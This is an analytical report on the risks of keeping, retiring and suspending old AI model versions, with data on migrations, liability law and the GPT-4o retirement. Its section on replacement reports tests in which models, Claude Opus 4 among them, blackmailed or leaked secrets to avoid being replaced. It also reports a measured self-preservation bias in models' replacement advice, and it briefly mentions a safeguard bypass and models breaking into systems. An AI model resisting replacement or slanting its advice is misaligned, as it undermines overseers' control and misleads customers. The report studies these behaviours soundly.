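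| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Failures a day | 100 | 45 |
| Harm per failure | $100 | $100 |
| Harm a day | $10,000 | $4,500 |

The old version gets 10% of the use and causes 69% of the harm. If its share of use is *q* and it fails *r* times as often as the new version, its share of the harm is

*qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*)

The older model causes half the incidents when its share of use, *q*, is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the ratio of its incident rate to the newer model's. That share is just under 5% here. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 misused outside files or login details about 12.6 times as often as Mythos 5.2. At that ratio, the older model would cause half the incidents with about 7% of the use.

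As the repair improves, the old version accounts for a larger share of the remaining harm. In the example, halving the new version's failure rate again would prevent $2,250 of harm a day, while moving half of the customers still on the old version to the new one would prevent $4,750.

The example assumes that a failure does equal harm on both versions. A failure could do more harm on the old version if the customers who stay on it are mostly those who no longer maintain their products.

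### How many versions are in service

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models and two deprecated ones, so customers could still use 18. Five of these were the newest in their lines (Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), and the other 13 had successors. One of the 13, Mythos Preview, had been deprecated for almost six months without a retirement date.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as two of the 16 active models and have the same earliest retirement date, but they share weights, so a fault in the weights affects both. Mythos 5 presumably gets far less use because only vetted users have access. However, it has fewer filters to stop a failure, and its users may give it riskier work, such as security testing.

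OpenAI doesn't list its active models on the page where it announces shutdowns. But in November, 15 snapshots of its text models still worked, counting only those with an announced shutdown.

These counts don't measure exposure, because 13 old versions could have 2% of a company's traffic or 40%. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only about 0.1% of users still chose that model each day, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. At that share, GPT-4o would have had to fail about 1,000 times as often as the other models to cause half the harm. That seems unlikely for most faults but less so for emotional reliance, since many of the remaining users were attached to GPT-4o in particular.

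### Who decides when an old version goes

| Route | Who decides when it ends | Can the developer add a filter meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot on the developer's API | The developer | Yes |
| Cloud platform | Often the platform | Depends on who runs the model |
| Dedicated capacity after shutdown | The developer and the customer, by agreement | Probably |
| Product with a model built in | The product's maker, unless the developer cuts it off | Yes, if the product calls a hosted model |
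| Downloaded weights | Anyone who has a copy | No |

OpenAI's API customers, for example, can use two fixed snapshots of GPT-4o, dated August and November 2024, until 14 January 2027, eleven months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Neither snapshot is the sycophantic version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Cloud platforms can keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Databricks, whose data platform includes access to other companies' models, kept Claude Sonnet 4 until 9 October 2026, according to its *AI models maintenance policy*. Anthropic had retired the model on its own API 116 days earlier. Databricks considers a model's popularity and production use when it sets a retirement date, so the most widely used old models may stay available longest.

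Anthropic now recommends Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Sonnet 4, while Databricks lists Sonnet 4.6, which has since had two successors. A customer who followed Databricks' advice in October moved to another old model.

Some of Databricks' other rules reduce exposure to old models. Once it labels a model as legacy, only customers who used the model in the previous 30 days can keep using it, so no new products depend on it. Databricks also automatically redirects some requests to a replacement model, but only when the replacement costs the same and works with existing software. On 19 November 2026, for example, it redirected requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

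A platform can also stop offering a model before its developer does. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to drop the standard GPT-4o snapshots on 1 October, three and a half months before OpenAI's date.

An OpenAI model may stay in use after its published shutdown date. OpenAI defines a model as shut down when it no longer accepts requests "through the standard API", and says that some customers may be able to keep using it on dedicated capacity. They have to arrange this with the sales team, so outsiders can't tell from the published dates whether a model is still in use.

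### How long customers stay

The best public data on customers' loyalty to particular models come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one API. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of billions of requests, totaling more than 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process). They could see which model each request went to, but not what the request contained.

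They grouped each model's users by the month they started and checked how many came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. Retention was highest among people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, with about 40% of each group still active in the fifth month. For the Claude group, that was around October, just after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

A similarly loyal group of users adopted GPT-4o mini in its launch month, July 2024, but people who adopted it later soon left. Gemini 2.0 Flash never had a loyal group, although it was one of the most heavily used models on the platform. So a model's popularity is a poor guide to how many customers will remain after its successor comes out.

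A few customers keep using an old model for years, even at a high price. In the same data, the original GPT-4 cost about $34 per million tokens, more than 200 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. It still got slightly more use than GPT-5 Pro, which was new and cost about the same.

The 40% is a share of users, not requests, so someone who tries the old model once a month counts as retained even if nearly all of their work has moved to the new one. On the other hand, OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy because customers can change models without opening a new account or learning a new API. Large companies with contracts and approval procedures probably switch more slowly.

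Other studies suggest that customers who stay with a model keep most of their use on it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses more detailed OpenRouter data and finds that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. The median application sent all its tokens to one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also finds that most companies concentrate their use on a single model, although a growing number were trying several.

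A new release doesn't necessarily take customers from an old one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of a new model rises quickly and levels off within weeks, and that some releases mainly attract new users. If a repaired model mainly attracts new users, total use grows and the old version's share falls, but the old version does as much harm as before.

Scientists seem to keep models much longer than OpenRouter's customers do. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and counted only the papers that used a model to produce their results. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after four years. Use of those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half, which is still longer than GPT-5's entire service life of 16 months.

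Trišović estimates that a model's useful life in science, the time its use stays above half its peak, has shortened by 23% with each release year. The trend remained when she varied the minimum age of the models, but some of it could come from the data, which end in 2025. A 2023 model whose use was still rising then had no measurable peak, so the estimate excludes it and keeps only the models that peaked sooner. Papers also appear months after the work is done, so actual use peaked earlier than use in published papers.

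Users often don't record which version they have. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to extract the names of all models reported as used in 74,029 papers on language technology. The extraction was 94.6% accurate in a sample they checked by hand. Of 56,359 mentions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, only 14% named an exact snapshot.

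If researchers report a fault in one snapshot of GPT-4o, a reader of a paper that says only "GPT-4o" can't tell whether the fault affects the paper's results. Businesses may keep better records of which version they use, because their software has to request a model by name.

### Downloaded weights that nobody can recall

A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, or add a filter to them. Even if a website removes the files, people who have copies can share them elsewhere.

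Faults can also spread to other models, because people use published weights as a starting point for their own. Alibaba says its Qwen family includes more than 460 models and has over 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Repairing an original doesn't fix its derivatives unless their makers rebuild them from the new weights. Further training will have removed the original's fault from some derivatives and undone some of the original's safety training in others.

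Downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, skew heavily toward older ones. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded between January and August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). theCUBE Research found that only one of the 25 most downloaded models was also among the 25 most liked. Users mostly liked large new models but downloaded smaller, older ones that they had already built into their products.

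Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, released in 2024, had more than 500 million downloads in 2025 (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025). That count stops a year after each model's release, so it leaves out the last months of 2025. Use of these models may have fallen since. Fortune reports 227 million downloads for all of Meta's models in 2026, as of mid-August, though the two counts may use different methods.

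Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts, while a company may download a model once and then use it a billion times. Downloads are an even worse measure of harm, because models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of them. Many of these models do simple jobs such as matching search terms to documents, and can't give detailed advice on building a weapon. The figures do show that people leave old models in working products for years, and would probably do the same with more dangerous ones.

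Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it or add a filter without waiting for the developer. A careful hospital might do that, but a fraudster who chose an old model because it refuses fewer requests will not add safeguards to it.

### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

An old model can also stay in use inside a product whose buyers don't know which model it contains. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Toyland Report 2025*, published in November 2025, describes tests of AI toys, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on GPT-4o by default, three months after GPT-5 came out, although owners could choose another model on a website.

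With GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual topics explicitly and introduced new ones itself. When the testers switched it to a Mistral model, it explained step by step how to light a match.

GPT-4o produced some of the worst answers, but the tests don't show how much its age mattered, because the testers didn't report trying Kumma with a newer OpenAI model. When a reporter asked about failures in long conversations, OpenAI pointed to significant progress in GPT-5, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. But the dangerous answer from Mistral's model suggests that FoloToy's own safeguards were weak whichever model it used.

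The results for the other two toys support this. Curio's toy rocket and a robot called Miko 3 refused to answer most of the same questions. Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so its toy may also have used an OpenAI model, but with stricter limits. PIRG couldn't determine which model Miko 3 used.

Within about a week of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's rules on protecting minors (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear and carried out what it called a full week of rigorous review. It then changed the toy (The National, 2025). The bear was on sale again by 28 November (Malay Mail, 2025).

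Reports differ on which model the bear used after that. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy's website now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, though OpenAI didn't confirm that it had restored the company's access. AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports could be true, since owners can choose between models.

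The suspension probably got Kumma off GPT-4o within two weeks, far sooner than any retirement date would have. It worked because the toy sent its requests to OpenAI. If FoloToy had used downloaded weights, OpenAI could not have cut off its access. But the suspension applied only to FoloToy. Any other toy maker using GPT-4o could keep using it until January 2027, fourteen months after the report, unless OpenAI suspended that company too. A company that loses access to one developer's models can also buy from another, perhaps one with looser rules.

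### When it is safer to stay

Customers have good reasons to stay on an old version. They have seen how it fails, adjusted their instructions and added their own checks. A new model can undo some of that work. Customers who stayed on GPT-4o's November 2024 snapshot avoided the sycophantic update. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on harmful requests when it had no system prompt. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the answers before switching.

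The decision depends on how bad the known fault is compared with any faults the new version might have. Suppose a single customer makes all of the million daily requests to the old version in the first example. Moving to the new version would prevent $9,500 of harm a day. Suppose also that the new version has a 10% chance of an unexpected fault in this customer's product, which would occur once in 5,000 requests, cost $100 each time and take 30 days to notice. That fault would do $600,000 of harm, so the expected cost of moving is $60,000.

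| | Severe known fault | Minor known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by moving | $9,500 a day | $100 a day |
| Time until moving has paid off | 6 days | 600 days |
| Harm during two weeks of testing | $133,000 | $1,400 |
| Expected harm that testing could prevent | Up to $60,000 | Up to $60,000 |

A customer should test the new model before switching if the old model's fault is minor, and may do best to keep the old model until its retirement date is close. When the fault is severe, two weeks of careful testing does more harm than it could prevent, so the customer should switch at once or put a filter in front of the old model while testing the new one. It could also send a small part of its traffic to the new model first, to limit the damage if something goes wrong.

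A model's average failure rate may be a poor guide to how often a particular product will fail. A company that uses an old model to sort invoices will almost never encounter a fault that appears in conversations about self-harm, so it gains little by switching to a newer version, but a company that offers the same model as a companion for teenagers will encounter that fault often.

Knowing an old snapshot well is less of an advantage against attackers, who know it well too. A trick that works on one customer's product often works on others that use the same snapshot.

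Like a developer deciding whether to make a repair, a customer pays the full cost of moving to a newer version but bears only part of the harm from staying on the old one. If it acts only in its own interest, it will sometimes stay when moving would be safer overall.

Even a conscientious company needs to know how often each version fails at the kind of work the company does. Anthropic's and OpenAI's retirement announcement pages don't list the known faults of models still in use. Customers have to look for those in system cards, which are published before users have had a chance to find faults themselves.

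## What retiring a model solves and what it breaks

Retiring a model protects people from a fault in its weights more completely than anything else a developer can do, because even customers who never look up the model's faults stop using it. A developer can end a hosted model's service on a single day, although resellers may set other dates. Retirement also breaks every product that still depends on the model, and some users lose a model they value.

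### Software that stops working

Most customers seem to deal with a retirement only after it has happened. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for commits (recorded code changes) that named a retired model along with words such as "migrate" or "shutdown". Kim found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects and matched 5,139 of them to retirements that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced. Of those, 3,933 concerned models the companies had already shut down.

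Two researchers read a sample of 300 matches and judged that only 62% were real moves away from the retired model, so Kim corrected the main estimates for false matches. After the correction, 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. The median commit came 39 days after shutdown. Of the migrations that came after shutdown, 9% came within a week and 55% within three months.

For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of migrations were late. For OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants that had a full year's notice, about one in seven were. The individual retirements are less tidy than that comparison suggests. These figures are from before the correction:

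| Retirement | Notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 days | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

Kim estimates that a customer's odds of migrating late fall by about three quarters each time the notice period becomes 2.7 times as long. If 89% of customers are late with 60 days' notice, this implies that 76% would be late with 120 days and 55% with 240.

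I doubt that six months' notice helps as much as this. OpenAI gave almost exactly six months' notice for four of its retirements, and about 81% of those migrations were late, compared with 86% after Anthropic's much shorter notices. Much of the estimated effect comes from the Assistants API, which customers had to rewrite their software to leave. Leaving a model often means changing one name, and the bigger job may itself have made people plan ahead. The evidence that six months helps is therefore weak, and the evidence that a year helps comes from one unusual case.

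A late commit also doesn't always mean that the service broke. Of the real migrations that came after a shutdown, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no sign of a failure. The rest were mostly tidying of model lists. Since 82% of migrations came after a shutdown, this suggests that about a third of all migrations followed a visible failure. Some of the changes classed as planned may have followed failures that the programmer didn't mention, and projects that broke and were never repaired don't appear in the data. Companies with contracts and support staff may do better than the open-source projects on GitHub, but nobody has measured that.

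In about 8% of real migrations, the software had hidden the error, for example by showing users an apology or an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A product that gives a confident wrong answer because its model has been retired could do more harm than the fault the retirement was meant to fix.

Retirement does get customers to move to the replacement model, though. Of the migrations that named a destination, about 70% stayed with the same provider, usually moving to the replacement that provider recommended, and only 8% went to another provider. If the replacement contains a fix, retirement gets it to customers who would otherwise have ignored it.

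Few of these customers checked what else had changed. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a set of tests for the model's answers, 11% of the commits added a check of some kind, and 8% changed the instructions given to the model. Customers who switched from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 without such checks would probably not notice that Fable 5.1 handles harmful requests worse.

Experience doesn't seem to help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, though repairs came sooner in later retirements. Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones.

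### The conflict over notice

A longer notice gives customers more time to prepare, but it also keeps a faulty model running longer. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how severe the fault is. In the earlier hypothetical example, moving everyone off an old version prevented $9,500 of harm a day if its fault was severe and $100 a day if it was minor. Suppose the model has 1,000 customers, all of whom stay on it until the shutdown date, and 40% of late migrations involve an outage that costs $5,000. Suppose also that extending the notice from 60 to 180 days cuts late migrations from 89% to 65%, roughly as Kim's estimate implies.

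| | Severe fault | Minor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm from 120 more days of service | $1.14 million | $12,000 |
| Cost of outages avoided | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Cheaper notice period | 60 days | 180 days |

The longer notice pays off if the fault costs less than $4,000 a day. If the longer notice cuts late migrations by only eight percentage points, the threshold drops to about $1,300. A single minimum notice period for every retirement, such as Anthropic's 60 days or OpenAI's six months, will be too long for some faults and too short for others.

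Developers can avoid much of this conflict by announcing a model's shutdown date when they release it. If a model will be in service for a year and its shutdown date is set on the first day, its first customers get a year's notice with no added exposure. Microsoft sets its dates this way, but Kim's study didn't cover Microsoft. Anthropic publishes only the earliest date it might retire a model, which gives customers less reason to schedule their move to another one.

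Google's experience suggests that the shutdown date has to be firm. Google published an earliest possible shutdown date when it released Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in March 2026 it postponed the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June. Kim found no rush to migrate before or after either date. Migrations continued at 23 to 29 a week from February to July, and after correction 64% of migrations from Google's models were late. By contrast, fixes rose to 25 times their usual number in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns. Google may have turned the model off gradually, or few of these projects may still have relied on it.

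Retirement warnings could also reach more of the people who need them. Several projects learned of a retirement only from an error message, and an email is little use if it goes to a contractor who set up the account and left. Kim suggests putting warnings in API responses. OpenAI lets customers' software look up a model's shutdown date automatically, and Anthropic lets customers export a record of which models they are using, but both features depend on somebody deciding to check.

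Even customers who act in time may have to do more than change the model's name in their code. Some newer models reject settings that older ones accepted. For example, Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward return an error if a request uses a non-default "temperature", the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. Programs that only send a prompt needed a median of six added lines of code to switch models, but those built on a customer's own trained variant needed almost 700.

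### Withdrawing a model within hours

OpenAI's notice policy has an exception for safety or compliance, but I found no retirement that OpenAI attributes to it. The most likely candidate is GPT-4o, with its shortened notice in October 2026. Even that retirement looks more like routine cleanup than a response to a fault in the model, because GPT-4.1 and the small versions of both models got the same notice on the same day, with the same recommended replacement.

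The US government forced a much faster withdrawal in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison (2026) had a program sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it got its first error at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

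The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the company's side of the dispute, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

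Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July without retraining it. Instead, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

A suspension like this is a useful alternative to retirement. The developer stops the harm at once, adds a safeguard, and brings the model back. This suspension probably caused unusually little disruption, because few customers could have built products around the model in three days. Suspending a year-old model would break far more software, and Kim's results suggest that customers would take weeks to repair it.

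The episode also shows that a model's danger isn't the only thing that determines how fast a developer withdraws it. The June order concerned a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real systems, but it left Mythos 5 in service. It had some reason to do so, since few customers had access and filters protected the public version. However, its published retirement policy sets a minimum notice period without stating what kind of fault would make it withdraw a model early.

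### GPT-4o and the users who wanted to keep it

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without a transition period. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI announced a second retirement 15 days in advance and carried it out on 13 February 2026.

OpenAI's first attempt to retire GPT-4o probably kept the model in ChatGPT longer than a slower retirement would have. It stayed for another 190 days, and in October the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised paying adults that they would keep access for the time being. A developer that removes a model before its users accept the replacement may have to restore both the model and its faults.

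OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it retired GPT-4o in February because it had improved the personality of newer models and only a tiny share of users still chose GPT-4o. Officials also gave a safety reason in internal meetings, saying the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. Altman had hinted at this in October, when he said the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

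Rolling back GPT-4o's sycophantic update in April 2025 did not remove the tendency behind it. People involved in training the model told the Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained the model on their preferences. This helps explain both why users became attached to GPT-4o and why it could be dangerous. One user credits it with talking him out of suicide, while families of other users, in lawsuits against OpenAI, blame it for deaths.

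The Human Line Project, a support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would probably appear in many of the cases however safe it was, which weakens the count as evidence against it. The better evidence for moving users off GPT-4o is that clinicians found it gave more undesirable answers than OpenAI's retrained GPT-5.

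Wu studied the other side of the dispute, the Keep4o movement that campaigned to save the model. The 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts on the social network X between August 2025 and March 2026, and all used the movement's hashtag. An AI model sorted them by topic, by the reasons they gave and by what they demanded. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The table sets the four commonest against OpenAI's response:

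| Users' reason | Share of posts with a reason | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 37% | Treats emotional reliance as a safety problem and tests new models for it |
| The way it talked and the quality of its answers | 31% | Added settings for warmth and tone to newer models |
| Users' rights and the fairness of the decision | 29% | Gave 15 days' notice |
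| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Announced that the improvements to newer models were in place |

A successor can satisfy the users in the second row, and perhaps those in the fourth. Users in the first row are much harder to satisfy, because what they valued most is close to what OpenAI was trying to reduce. A replacement that gave them everything they missed could well have the same fault.

Much of the anger was about how OpenAI had behaved. Among posts that contained a demand, 46% were calls for the company to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% were calls to restore or maintain access, and 12% were requests for things like longer notice or a better replacement. OpenAI could have met some of these demands and still retired the model. It could have started by giving its safety reasons publicly, although with lawsuits pending it had an obvious motive not to.

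These percentages describe committed campaigners, who posted about ten times each on average. They can't show the views of the hundreds of thousands of people who still used GPT-4o each day. Early checks on the AI's sorting have so far covered only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts, and one person's judgments matched those of five AI models moderately well.

GPT-4o remained in use after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Business customers could keep using it in their customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice before removing the API alias for ChatGPT's version of the model. OpenAI left the fixed snapshots running. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some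 ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users responded to the retirement by building their own versions.

Because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but not from the API, people can still use the model without the protections built into ChatGPT. Those most likely to go to that trouble are the ones most attached to it. If safety was a main reason for the retirement, OpenAI had a good case for closing the API versions to new customers on the same day.

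### How models behave when they face replacement

Anthropic has another reason to be careful about retirement, because some models have misbehaved in tests when they learned they were about to be replaced. In the best-known test, a model working for a fictional company reads emails showing that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. Willison reports that models from every developer resorted to actions such as blackmail or leaking secrets in at least some cases, when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals.

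These scenarios were fictional and left the models few other options. Anthropic found that Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means, such as arguing for its own preservation, when they were available.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has done so on the same evaluation. Anthropic believes that the behavior came mainly from the initial training, and that its safety training, which was almost entirely ordinary chat, failed to remove it for that reason. Good scores on this evaluation don't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

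A milder bias is easier to find. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace its current AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model answered twice. It was told first that it was the current system, and then that it was the candidate to replace it. They measured the bias as the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

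A model that judged only by the scores would get close to 0%. Most of the 23 models exceeded 40%. GPT-5.2 got 61% and its predecessor GPT-5.1 got 20%, so a successor can be worse in this respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%. Models defending their place cited switching costs and proven reliability, but they dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate. The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better. It shrank when models had more time to reason, and when the description presented the successor as a continuation of the same system.

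I hesitate to call this self-preservation. A model with no aversion to being replaced would produce the same result if it took the side of whatever role it was given, much as a salesperson would. Either way, the customer gets unreliable advice. AI coding assistants had a recorded role in 43% of the commits Kim matched, and a customer who asks one of them whether to replace its underlying model may get a biased answer.

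### Keeping retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that retiring models does harm: models may misbehave to avoid it, users lose models they value, researchers can no longer study retired models, and, most speculatively, the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. In response, it promised to preserve the weights of its released models and to interview each model before retirement about its development and use. It also promised to keep the results and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

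Promising that retirement is reversible is meant to give a model less reason to resist it. Nobody has shown that this promise changes how models behave outside tests, but it costs little and doesn't prevent a developer from retiring a faulty model on schedule.

In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked Anthropic to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic did much more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying users can still use Opus 3 on claude.ai, and others can apply for API access. Opus 3 had also said it was interested in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to post its essays weekly for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic doesn't promise other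 models the same treatment and acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers.

Retiring Opus 3 therefore did not end people's exposure to it. That matters little if the few people who still use it know what they have chosen, but the same arrangement for GPT-4o would have kept that model available to the users OpenAI was worried about.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the commitments excellent first steps. He argues that future models will learn how developers treated earlier ones and will behave accordingly, whether or not models have moral standing. He also passes on a suggestion that outsiders conduct some of the interviews, since recent Claude models are reportedly more reserved with Anthropic's staff. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he urges Anthropic to stop deprecating models altogether. That would spare customers broken software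 and hurried migrations, but it would also keep models with unrepaired faults in service indefinitely. Letting researchers apply for access, as with Opus 3 on the API, would give them most of what they need at much less risk.

Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, fully supports archiving weights but regards talk of model welfare as "bizarre science fiction". The Decoder reports complaints that the treatment of Opus 3 makes it hard to tell philosophical caution from marketing.

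Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* takes the welfare argument seriously but objects to the safety argument. He argues that if a developer has to choose its policies to avoid provoking a model, it should never have deployed that model. He also points out that a model might be found after release to have extremely dangerous abilities. Keeping its weights would then risk their theft, so the developer might do better to delete them, but Anthropic has promised not to do this.

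That risk grows with the pace of releases. At one model every 38 days, Anthropic adds nine or ten sets of weights a year that it has to guard for as long as the company exists, and each is likely to be more capable than the last. An exception for models that prove too dangerous to store would weaken the commitment only slightly if Anthropic stated in advance who could invoke it and on what evidence.

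## Laws, contracts and prices that extend a developer's responsibility

Developers can take back most of what they promise about old models. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-4o's API customers half the notice promised in its policy. A law, contract or price can extend a developer's responsibility by changing a term in its decision about whether to make a fix: its share of the harm (*s*), the uses the fix would still protect (*U*), or the cost of the fix (*C*).

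| Instrument | Term it mainly changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Raises *s* | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| US lawsuits over GPT-4o | Raise *s*, especially for known faults | Families began suing in August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Raises *s* through penalties during a fixed support period | Reporting duties since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
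| EU AI Act | Raises *s* through fines, but can also raise *C* | Fines for developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Raises *s* slightly | In effect since January 2026 |
| Paid access after shutdown | Raises *U* | OpenAI offers it to some customers |
| Shared reporting of AI flaws | Raises *U* by revealing faults sooner | Mostly a proposal |

### Liability for a hosted model

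The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It counts software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the binding articles, include software that people use over a network or rent as a service, so a hosted model such as Claude or GPT should be covered.

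Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose that defense if the defect comes from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and the product is still within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, and the developer of a hosted model can supply them until it shuts the model down.

The Directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, but a developer that leaves a model unrepaired may have to pay for the injuries that follow. The scope of this liability is debatable, because the binding article refers to safety in general, while its explanatory recital discusses cybersecurity flaws. Even if a court read the article narrowly, it could still hold the developer liable for a fault that was in the model from the start.

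Releasing a better model doesn't by itself make the old one defective, so a claimant couldn't win just by showing that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves better than Fable 5. But courts also consider when a product left its maker's control. A developer can keep control of a hosted model until retiring it, so a court could judge an old model partly by what people had come to expect by the time it was retired.

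Under other provisions, describing a fault in a system card is no defense, because warnings can't make a defective product safe. A developer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. This exception doesn't depend on what the developer itself knew, so choosing not to look for defects doesn't help it avoid liability.

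The Directive leaves out many of the harms that AI models cause. It compensates people, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. It might cover the harm if a chatbot worsens somebody's psychosis, but it doesn't cover the purely financial loss that results if a model gives a bookkeeper a false figure.

A product with a model built in can have two liable manufacturers. If a faulty model caused an AI toy to injure a child, the family could claim against both the toy maker and the model's developer. The developer could defend itself by proving that the toy's design or the toy maker's instructions had caused the defect. Neither company could use a contract to exclude the child's claim.

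The Directive treats downloaded models differently. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights commercially generally isn't liable for damage that occurs because the owner didn't install a security update the company supplied.

### When the new liability rules start to matter

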